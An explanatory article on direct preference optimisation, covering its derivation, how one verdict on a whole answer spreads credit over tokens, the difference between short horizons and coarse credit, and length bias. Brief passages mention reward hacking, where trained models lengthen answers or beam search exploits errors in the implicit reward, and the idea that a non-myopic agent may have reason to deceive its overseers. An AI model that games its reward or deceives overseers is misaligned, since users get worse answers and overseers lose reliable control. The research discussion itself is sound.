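# Weaknesses of direct preference optimisation, and the problem of long and multi-step outputs

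## How direct preference optimisation works, and what "myopic" can mean

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example has a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model rated as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to replace a longer procedure, which first trained a separate model to score answers and then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores.

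DPO made preference training much easier for groups without large engineering teams, and some developers still use it. *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course on post-training lists several releases from the second half of 2025 that used it, among them Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose developers applied DPO to whole reasoning traces. Lambert thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one. One proposed explanation for this limit is that DPO is "myopic". Whether that criticism is fair depends on exactly what the training formula rewards and on which of two different complaints "myopic" refers to.

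### From next-token prediction to preference pairs

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It produces an answer one token at a time by repeating this prediction, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 1*. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters to give more probability to the token that actually came next.

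A model with only this training continues text plausibly, but the continuation may not be a good answer. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A good model should be able to recognise the misconception, but should not state it as true in half of its answers on the subject.

Supervised fine-tuning is usually the next stage. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now on prompts with good answers, which it learns to imitate. Somebody has to write those answers, and they don't show the model what to avoid. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, so developers also collect preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected.

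Before 2023 the standard way to use such pairs had two stages. Developers first trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones. They then trained the language model to earn higher scores, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Under PPO the language model writes fresh answers and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected, and limits how far any single update can move the model. Another network, the value model, provides the expectation by estimating at each token how much reward is still to come. This process takes substantial computing resources. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models in memory at once, compared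 with two for DPO.

A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), doesn't use a value model. It samples several attempts at the same task and scores each one relative to the rest of the group. In its basic form, it gives every token in an attempt the same relative score. PPO and GRPO are both online methods, which learn from outputs the model generates during training. The original form of DPO is offline and learns only from a fixed set of pairs.

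### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the same objective as the two-stage method. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer, $r(x,y)$ for the reward and $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives to the answer. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The goal is

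$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second penalises the model for differing from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards text that the reward model scores unreliably, or keep repeating a few high-scoring answers.

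This problem has an exact solution, and reaching it takes only a few lines of algebra. Since the KL term is itself an average over the model's answers, both terms fit under one expectation. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ merges everything into a single ratio:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{u(y\mid x)}\right],\qquad u(y\mid x)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

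This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It is not one, because summed over all answers it does not come to 1. Dividing it by its own sum repairs that. The sum is the normalising constant, or partition function,

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and it depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward but not on $\pi$. So the objective becomes a KL divergence minus $\log Z(x)$, and training can only affect the divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore

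$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt had only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, and let $\beta$ be 0.1. The exponential factors are $e^{2}\approx 7.39$ and $e^{-3}\approx 0.05$, so $Z$ is about 3.72 and the optimal model gives the first answer a probability of about 0.993. The sum for $Z$ has only two terms here, but for real text it runs over every string the model could produce. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ strings of 100 tokens alone. Nobody can compute $Z$ exactly, so the closed-form solution looks useless in practice.

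The way round this is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)+\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Any reward function can thus be written in terms of the model that is optimal for it, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. In the two-answer example, that term is 0.131. The optimal model's log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, are 0.069 and −0.431, each 0.131 less than the true reward, so the difference between them is 0.5, the same as between the true rewards.

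Differences are all that the preference labels call for. The standard statistical account of pairwise choice, which Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952, gives each option a hidden score and sets the probability of choosing one over the other at

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance either way, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. The model is an idealisation. It assumes that one number per answer captures what the judges want, so it cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

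Substituting the expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry formula puts $\beta\log Z(x)$ on both sides of a subtraction, and it cancels. This works because both answers reply to the same prompt; in tasks where an environment replies unpredictably along the way, the corresponding terms need not cancel. What remains contains only two models whose probabilities a computer can easily evaluate. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the observed label, averaged over the dataset:

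$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The implicit reward of an answer, $\hat r(x,y)$ for short, is $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. As Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, stresses, DPO does learn a reward model. The language model doubles as that reward model, so there is no second network to train.

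Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution loses no generality. Two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent reward functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal model. As long as the reference model gives every answer some probability, each class of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. However, the theorem does not guarantee that training on a finite set of pairs will reach the optimum.

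### One pair, worked through

Suppose $\beta=0.1$, the default in the 2023 experiments, and that partway through training the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2, so the model gives it about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does. The rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3, so its probability is about a twentieth of what it was originally. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this margin into a preference probability of $\sigma(0.5)\approx 0.62$, and the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.62\approx 0.47$.

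The gradient of the loss shows what the next update does with the pair:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big],\qquad w=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r)-\hat r(x,y_c)\big).$$

A step against this gradient raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The weight $w$ is the probability of the wrong ordering under the implicit reward, here $\sigma(-0.5)\approx 0.38$. It is near 0 for pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin and near 1 for pairs that it gets badly wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

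| Gap between log-ratios ($\beta=0.1$) | Margin | Preference probability | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 (wrong order) | −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 (the case above) | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The last row shows why a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. At $\beta=0.1$, the loss does not become small until the log-ratios are about 40 apart. At $\beta=0.5$, the value used for summarisation in the 2023 experiments, a gap of 8 gives the same margin. The loss depends only on the gap, so log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss as +2 and −3, even though in the first case the chosen answer would have become less probable.

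### Every token carries the same coefficient

The derivation treats an answer as one indivisible object, but a model produces it token by token. The probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Substituting this into the gradient gives one term per token. In the worked case, $\beta w$ is about 0.038, so each token of the chosen answer has a coefficient of +0.038 and each token of the rejected answer has a coefficient of −0.038. The coefficient does not depend on what the token contributed.

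If a rejected twelve-step solution to a mathematics problem goes wrong at the ninth step, the tokens in the eight correct steps carry the same −0.038 as those in the mistaken one. Xiao and colleagues object that, on complex tasks, DPO penalises the entire output for a single mistake in a long chain of reasoning.

The objection is sound but incomplete, because equal coefficients need not produce equal changes. Each coefficient multiplies its token's gradient, which is typically small where the model was already nearly certain of the token. If the two answers in a pair open with identical text, the terms for that text cancel. The equal coefficients are also compatible with a more favourable reading of the same sum. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) argues that the trained model's probabilities amount to a separate reward for each token.

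The older method also starts with a single reward for the whole answer. In standard practice, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point out, PPO receives the learned reward only at the last token, and the earlier tokens directly receive only the penalty for departing from the reference model. Unlike DPO, however, the older method has a value model, which is meant to spread that one reward back over the tokens. The value model only makes an estimate at each token, and the estimate can be poor, so Xiao and colleagues overstate the case when they write that it lets the older method pinpoint exactly which step went wrong.

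### Two complaints under one name

In the literature on AI safety, "myopia" has a fairly definite meaning. *Reduced instrumental incentives*, a page on the forum LessWrong, defines it as short-sightedness in planning, the neglect of long-term consequences in favour of the short term. *Open Problems with Myopia* makes one version exact by describing an agent with a "time discount rate of zero". The phrase can mislead, since an economist who discounts the future at a rate of zero counts it in full. What the essay means is that later rewards get a weight of zero. In the usual notation an agent values a sequence of rewards as

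$$R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2 R_3+\dots,$$

and the myopic agent has $\gamma=0$, so that only $R_1$ remains. The essay illustrates this with a button that brings a reward of +1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. The myopic agent presses it. An agent that gave the next episode any weight above a tenth would leave it alone.

This is a short horizon, like that of a shop assistant on commission who talks a customer into a coat that does not fit. The assistant is paid for the sale, and the commission does not account for the returned coat or the lost customer. A language model's messages can likewise be judged without regard to their effect on later turns. A turn is one model message, after which a user or an environment replies. For example, a model asked to book a flight might guess the date or ask for it. A judge who looks only at that message may well prefer the confident booking, even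 though the question would have led to a better result two turns later.

Both the training data and the derivation of DPO can give it a short horizon in this sense. In one of the 2023 datasets, each dialogue ended with a labelled pair of candidate replies, so the data did not include anything the user might have said next. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues describe the original derivation as a bandit problem, in which an agent takes one action and collects a reward. Here the action is the whole answer. If the task really ends with the answer, nothing is lost by looking no further. The early tests of DPO were all of this kind, so they provide very little evidence about a task with forty turns. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of up to 6 billion parameters to continue film reviews, summarise forum posts and answer single questions. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written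 references about 61% of the time, and PPO's beat them about 57% of the time.

Even in conversation, the short horizon comes more from the labels than from the loss. A reward model trained on the same pairs would have the same short horizon, and PPO would then optimise against it. If the judges instead compared messages by how the conversations eventually turned out, DPO could train on those labels with the same loss.

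The other complaint is coarse credit, meaning that one verdict covers the whole output without showing which part earned it. A student who gets back a ten-page exam script with "fail" on the cover and no marks in the margin cannot tell whether page two or page nine was at fault, even if the examiner read every line. Working that out is the problem of credit assignment, and the twelve-step solution with one slip is an example. This is not myopia in the strict sense of looking only at the immediate reward, because a verdict on a finished answer takes in the consequences of the first token through to the last.

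Either fault can occur without the other. If an agent takes forty actions and then receives a single pass or fail, it has coarse credit but a long horizon. If a supervisor instead approves or rejects each action on how it looks at that moment, the agent has fine credit but a short horizon. A developer who responds to the claim that DPO is "myopic" by labelling each step separately may therefore fix the coarse credit but introduce a short horizon, unless each label takes account of where the step leads.

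Both complaints concern the training signal, and neither shows how the resulting model reasons. *Open Problems with Myopia* separates myopic training from myopic cognition and argues that the first does not guarantee the second. It also treats myopia as desirable, because an agent that never gives up reward now for reward later would seem to have less reason to deceive its overseers. The same property is a defect for someone who wants a model to finish a long task.

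## Can one verdict on a whole answer credit its separate steps?

A preference label covers a whole answer, and DPO's gradient gives every token in that answer the same coefficient. Critics usually infer that DPO cannot separate a step that decided the outcome from one that made no difference, and so handles long answers badly. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that because an answer's score is a sum over its steps, every step comes under the same optimisation pressure, and the model cannot distinguish a mistaken step from the correct ones before it.

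Standard GRPO shares DPO's problem of coarse credit, as *Know When to Stop* (2026) points out. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives an example from a related algorithm that combines several rewards. A model wrote a database query with one wrong column, and the algorithm credited the entire query, including that column, because the other rewards outweighed the penalty for the error.

A single preference pair doesn't identify which steps of an answer deserve credit, but training averages over thousands of pairs. A harmless step appears in both chosen and rejected answers, so the updates that raise and lower its probability mostly cancel, whereas a mistake appears mainly in rejected answers and is mostly pushed down.

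### How much credit survives the averaging

A toy model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose an answer has $n$ steps, each right with probability 0.9 independently of the others, and the answer is right only if all of them are. Every pair sets a right answer against a wrong one. The chosen answer then contains only correct steps. In the rejected answer, the probability that a given step is correct is

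$$\frac{0.9-0.9^n}{1-0.9^n},$$

where the numerator is the chance that this step is right and some other step is wrong.

If we treat a correct step at a given position as the same in both answers, and ignore the weight $w$, which varies from pair to pair, the chosen answer contributes a push of +1 towards the correct step. The rejected answer contributes −1 whenever it also gets that step right. The average net push is therefore 1 minus the expression above, or $0.1/(1-0.9^n)$.

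| Steps | Answers that are right | Correct steps in a rejected answer | Net push towards a correct step | Pairs for a clear signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 47% | 0.53 | 45 |
| 10 | 35% | 85% | 0.15 | 530 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 90% | 0.10 | 1,240 |

A rejected answer of 50 steps has on average 45 correct steps and 5 wrong ones, and critics are right that DPO pushes all 50 down. But the net push towards the correct step stays positive, and as answers get longer it levels off at 0.1 instead of falling to zero.

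The last column gives the number of pairs at which the push towards a correct step is five times as large as the noise. To estimate the noise, suppose a step can open with "so" or "thus", each half the time and with no bearing on the result. The pushes on "so" would cancel exactly over infinitely many pairs, but over $N$ pairs they leave a random remainder of typical size $\sqrt{0.5/N}$. Going from 2 steps to 50 requires about 27 times as much data, so coarse credit slows learning in this model but does not prevent it.

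The net push doesn't account for how hard it is to get a right answer, which the second column shows. A model that solves 0.5% of the 50-step problems needs about 194 attempts to produce one right answer, so a developer may struggle to build a pair at all.

Two of the assumptions matter a great deal. One is that errors are independent of each other. In mathematics a wrong step usually spoils whatever builds on it, so Jia, Fang and colleagues treat everything after the first error as wrong. Under that rule, correct steps make up only 24%, 36% and 17% of rejected answers with 2, 10 and 50 steps respectively. The figure of 90% correct steps in a long rejected answer therefore depends on errors being independent.

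The other assumption is that the same step recurs. Few datasets have hundreds of pairs on one problem, and two correct versions of a step rarely use the same words. The averaging must therefore span different problems and phrasings, so it works only to the extent that the model generalises across similar mistakes.

### Shared openings cancel

In one situation DPO gives no blame at all to the correct steps of a rejected answer. Let both answers open with the same text $z$, after which the chosen one continues with $u$ and the rejected one with $v$. Then

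$$\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi(y_r\mid x)=\log\pi(u\mid x,z)-\log\pi(v\mid x,z),$$

because $\log\pi(z\mid x)$ appears in both answers and drops out. The same happens with the reference model. The gradient has no term for $z$, and the loss is exactly what DPO would compute if the prompt were $x$ followed by $z$.

If the chosen answer shares its first eight steps word for word with the earlier twelve-step solution that goes wrong at the ninth, the loss compares the two answers only from the ninth step onwards. The update can still shift the probabilities of the first eight steps, since the network uses the same parameters for every step, but nothing in the loss directly lowers them.

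The openings of two answers cancel only if they match exactly. If one answer begins "Let x be the number of apples" and the other "Call the number of apples x", nothing cancels, even though the openings mean the same thing. Answers that a model samples independently tend to diverge early, so the cancellation helps little with ordinary preference data. Methods that compare single steps deliberately give both answers the same opening.

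### Tokens as actions

The calculation so far covers the updates made during training. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues examine what the finished model represents if training succeeds, and find that it assigns credit much more finely than the single coefficient suggests.

They describe writing an answer as a decision process over tokens. The state $s$ is the prompt plus all the text so far, and the action $a$ is the next token. The new state $s'$ is the old state with that token appended, so the transition involves no chance. The process stops at the end of the answer. Each action may earn a reward $r(s,a)$, and a judge's preference between two answers depends on their total rewards.

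Two quantities summarise the future. The value $V^*(s)$ is the reward that the optimal model can expect from $s$ onwards, after subtracting the penalty for departing from the reference model. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the corresponding total if the model writes the token $a$ now and continues optimally. The Bellman equation, a standard relation in reinforcement learning, links them by splitting the total into what the model gets now and what it can expect afterwards:

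$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)+V^*(s').$$

The value of a finished answer is zero. With the KL penalty, the optimal model picks tokens with probability

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms of this formula, and substituting the Bellman equation for $Q^*$, gives the central identity:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s).$$

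The left side is the implicit reward of one token, and the right side is the token's immediate reward plus the change it makes to expected future reward. A token with no immediate reward that ruins the rest of the answer therefore gets a low implicit reward. So at the optimum, DPO accounts for how each token affects the rest of the answer.

Summing the identity over a whole answer cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus $V^*$ at the prompt. Both answers in a pair start from the same prompt, so this remaining value cancels when they are compared, as $\log Z(x)$ did in the original derivation, and the result is the ordinary DPO loss. The derivation assumes that $s$ and $a$ fully determine $s'$, so it no longer holds if the environment responds unpredictably.

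The twelve-step solution shows how precise this credit could be. Suppose a right final answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, with no other rewards, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The reference model gets each step right with probability 0.9 and never recovers from a mistake. If $P$ is its chance of success from a given point, the value at that point is $\beta\log\big(1+P(e^{1/\beta}-1)\big)$.

| Part of the solution | Value before | Value after | Implicit reward |
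|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–8, correct | 0.516 | 0.824 | +0.308 in total |
| Step 9, the mistake | 0.824 | 0 | −0.824 |
| Steps 10–12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The judge saw only that the final answer was wrong, yet the optimal model's log-ratios are slightly positive for the eight good steps, strongly negative for the mistake, and zero for the steps that could no longer change the result. During training, every token in this answer would have had the same negative coefficient. The differences in credit between steps come from balancing many such updates against each other.

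An implicit reward marks where the prospects of success changed, which may not be where the reward was given. Suppose one judge gives a point at the end for a right answer, while another gives parts of the point as the solution progresses and takes them back after a mistake. Both give each answer the same total, so they lead to the same preferences and the same optimal model. Comparisons of whole answers therefore cannot reveal which judge was used. This doesn't matter for choosing the next token, since the best choice is the same under both.

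A stronger reservation is that the identity applies to good and bad models alike. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues observe that any language model, even one with no preference training, is optimal for some reward function. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for any training loss: the log-ratio summed up to some point in an answer equals a kind of average of the whole-answer score over the reference model's continuations from that point. The proof needs only that probabilities sum to 1. It guarantees that the step scores agree with the model's own score for the whole answer, but whether either score is correct depends on the data.

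### What complete comparisons would fix

With enough data, labels on whole answers would determine the credit for each step. Suppose an answer has two steps, each of which can be A or B, and only AA is right. The reference model gives each of the four possible answers a probability of 25%. As before, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5.

Judges who follow the Bradley–Terry formula prefer AA to AB 73% of the time. A developer with enough labels can measure that frequency and calculate that the reward difference is 1. Similar comparisons show that AB, BA and BB are equally good. The reward differences determine the ratios between the answers' optimal probabilities. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, AA gets 71% and the other three get about 9.6% each.

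The next-token probabilities follow from the probabilities of whole answers. The answers that start with A have a combined probability of 81%, so the optimal probability of writing A first is 81%. After an A, the probability of a second A is 71/81, or 88%. After a B, the two continuations are equally likely, as they were under the reference model, because the answer fails either way. The labels on whole answers therefore determined the optimal probability at every step, even though nobody labelled the steps.

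The same reasoning works for answers of any length if the comparisons link every possible answer to every other and the judges' choices fit the formula. The difficulty is the number of possible answers, since fifty steps with two options each already give about $10^{15}$, and a real model has thousands of options at each token.

A real dataset leaves most of the division of credit among steps undetermined, because a single pair constrains only the difference between the two answers' total log-ratios. Suppose the rejected twelve-step answer has a total log-ratio of −3. The loss is the same whether all of it falls on the ninth step, each step gets −0.25, or all of it falls on a line break near the end. Other pairs may rule out some of these allocations. Where they do not, the allocation depends on the network and on how training proceeds.

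Shared parameters can help. A network trained on a thousand rejected answers with the same algebraic slip can learn to avoid it on new problems. But shared parameters can also cause training to penalise text that merely looks similar. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representations through a small extra layer. The two kinds can share the same data, loss and starting model, and differ only in how they compute the score. The implicit ones relied more on superficial cues in the tokens. They often generalised worse, both when the wording changed and on data like those in training.

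### How much harder whole-answer labels are in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, offer the best theoretical defence of coarse labels. They study a learner that sees complete attempts with only a total score for each, and they fit a reward for each step so that the sums match the totals. The error in the resulting estimate of how well a model performs is at most proportional to

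$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{C/N},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of attempts and $C$ a measure of coverage. $C$ is large if the model under study often reaches situations that are rare in the data. Up to such polynomial factors in $H$, learning from totals is no harder than learning from step labels, and the authors extend the result to preference pairs and to DPO.

Polynomial growth can still be steep. Keeping the bound constant requires $N$ to grow with the cube of $H$, so going from 10 steps to 50 could take 125 times as many attempts, even if $C$ stayed the same. This is an upper bound, and the number actually needed may well be lower.

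Coverage is the larger difficulty for language. The result is powerful in settings like board games, where many sequences of moves lead to the same position and the data only have to cover the positions. In the token-level process, the state is the entire text so far, so different texts never lead to the same state. Covering the final states therefore means covering whole answers, and $C$ can grow exponentially with length. The theorem remains true, but most of its benefit disappears unless the network can identify different texts that amount to the same situation.

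*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on the limits of language model reasoning, puts the advantage of step labels at a factor of about $n/\ln n$ for a chain of $n$ steps, which is 6.7 at 20 steps and 21.7 at 100. It presents this as compatible with the theorem because a factor of that size is polynomial. It recommends step labels when a developer can verify that the chain has no redundant steps, and otherwise treats outcome labels as equally efficient.

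Experiments on reward models have favoured step labels since *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which reward models picked the best of 500 solutions to each mathematics problem. Models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcomes at every amount of data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie suggest that such gaps, where they exist, probably come from the algorithms rather than the labels.

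### Do DPO's token rewards find the mistake?

The original evidence that a verdict on a whole answer can credit its separate parts is an illustration in *From r to Q*. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, on summaries of Reddit posts. The writer of one post had given a salary expectation of $38,000 to $45,000 and been offered $38,000. The researchers inserted two errors into a correct summary, giving the offer as $250,000 and the entry-level job as a "management position". They coloured each token by its implicit reward. The false tokens stood out, even those in the second error, while the others kept similar values.

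The researchers show two more examples of the same kind, involving a "busted knee" and an "iPhone". They call the results qualitative and ask for a larger study. Three hand-made cases, with no count of successes and failures, show that DPO can locate an error but not how often it does. These errors also openly contradict the post. A sign error in the middle of a derivation would give the model much less evidence of a mistake.

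Their second piece of evidence comes from beam search, a way of generating text that keeps several promising partial answers at each token instead of one. If the trained model's probabilities include future value, searching for the most probable answer is the same as searching for the one with the highest reward after subtracting the penalty. On 256 test prompts, using five beams instead of one raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-approved ones by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the share fell again.

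The gain fits the theory but is weak evidence for credit assignment. The baseline was the same model without search, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of DPO from the general benefit of searching for probable text. The decline with more beams suggests that the implicit reward was accurate only near text the model would normally write. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues interpreted the growing length as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the reward.

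Later examples look worse for DPO. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, show DPO's token rewards on a school mathematics problem. Line breaks received large rewards in both the chosen and the rejected solution, while decisive amounts such as "$7" and "$133" did not stand out. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO gave nearly uniform rewards to the tokens of another pair, although it did mark down a few wrong ones, including an incorrect "13". Both works propose a replacement for DPO's token rewards, and their examples were chosen to show its advantages, so these examples are no more representative than the salary case.

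Chen and colleagues trained a separate model to score tokens, using only preferences between whole answers. When they used its scores for reinforcement learning with PPO, accuracy on mathematics averaged 5.85 points higher than with a reward model that scores only complete answers. The labels were as coarse as DPO's, so labelling only whole answers does not by itself prevent useful credit for tokens. In their view, DPO's weakness is that it uses the same probabilities to generate text and to score it. A model can give a wrong token a high probability, which is then mistaken for a high reward.

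The token rewards also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked which tokens had the largest implicit rewards at successive checkpoints. The ranking gradually approached its final form, but the top fifth of tokens at earlier checkpoints had only limited overlap with the top fifth at the end.

Two larger tests used mathematics, where the final answer is easy to check. In one, Yuan and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on about 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. They then used the log-ratios to score each step of new solutions from three models, including the original Llama 3.1 8B. They rated each solution by its worst step and picked the best out of 4, 16 or 64. The three models solved 39% of the problems on average with a single attempt. Selection with the DPO-trained scorer raised that to 50.4%. A scorer trained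 on estimated step labels reached 47.8%, and collecting its data and training it took far more computation. Scoring with the original model's own probabilities gave 45.8%.

So the training added something, but perhaps less than the rise from 39% to 50% suggests. Also, choosing among finished solutions does not require finding the mistake. A scorer that misidentifies the faulty step will still choose well if its lowest scores fall within wrong solutions.

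In the same experiment, Yuan and colleagues had the DPO-trained scorer solve problems itself. Its accuracy was 25.8%, compared with 45.2% before training. This is hard to reconcile with an optimistic reading of the theory, because a model whose probabilities had come close to those of the optimal model should have become a better solver. Of the four losses they compared, only one improved the model's own accuracy, and it produced the worst scorer. How accurately a trained model ranks finished solutions is evidently a poor guide to the text it will write.

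Jia, Fang and colleagues directly tested how well scorers locate errors. They used ProcessBench, a set of worked solutions in which human annotators marked the first wrong step. A scorer has to identify that step or recognise that the solution has no error. Its F1 score, out of 100, combines its accuracy on solutions with and without errors. They trained several kinds of scorer on two small models.

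| Scorer | F1 with Llama 3.2 3B | F1 with Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio score, whole-answer labels | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| Step labels estimated from rollouts | 21.8 | 27.8 |
| Whole-answer labels, emphasis on the weakest step | 37.6 | 40.2 |

The log-ratio scorer found some errors, and it beat the scorer trained on step labels made by sampling continuations. But it did much worse on harder problems. With the Llama model, it scored 54.8 on school problems and 12.4 on olympiad-level ones. It was also trained on individual right and wrong answers with a cross-entropy loss, so these numbers don't measure DPO's pair loss, although the log-ratio score has the same form and gives each step the same weight.

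Good step labels make a much larger difference than you would expect from these numbers. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists two Qwen scorers, trained on step labels, that reach 73.5 and 78.3 on the same benchmark. Other scorers it lists were also trained on step labels but reach only between 27 and 42, so labelling every step does not guarantee a high score.

The third row of the table comes from Jia, Fang and colleagues' method. Their scorer estimates, after each step, the probability that the solution already contains an error. It combines these estimates into one verdict by giving more weight to the steps that look worst, on the reasoning that a single mistake is enough to spoil a proof. DPO's score, by contrast, is a plain sum. In a further experiment, the researchers took solutions that people had annotated step by step and kept only whether each solution contained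 an error. A scorer trained on those labels came close to one trained on the full annotations. However, the scorer is a separate reward model, so using it to train a language model would bring back the extra network that DPO was designed to remove.

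## How answer length and token position distort the training signal

DPO scores an answer by summing over its tokens, with the same coefficient at every position. Because the sum depends on the number of tokens, DPO can teach a model to write longer answers than people want. Treating every position equally is also a problem if the start of an answer matters more than the end, and two methods from 2025 address this by favouring the start.

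### How longer answers build larger margins

Tiny changes in probability at each token can add up to a large preference for longer answers. Suppose the reference model ends its answer with probability 1% at each token, so that its answers average 100 tokens. If training halves that probability, the average length doubles. Each token that continues an answer becomes only about 0.5% more probable, but over 100 extra tokens these increases add up to a log-ratio of about 0.5 in favour of the longer answer. If most of the chosen answers in a dataset are the longer ones, this change lowers the loss on most pairs regardless of content.

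Judges tend to favour length. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment with GPT-4 as the judge, in which models' win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in their answers. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore defines length bias more narrowly, as only those differences in reward that come from length when correctness is the same.

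Park and colleagues were the first to measure how DPO affects answer length, using Pythia 2.8B. The chosen answers in their data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. Yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average. In one dialogue run, the length almost doubled within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate peaked at the same point, and further training made the answers longer but no better.

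The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training data, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on the models' own answers. The researchers concluded that the models were exploiting errors in the reward on text unlike the training data.

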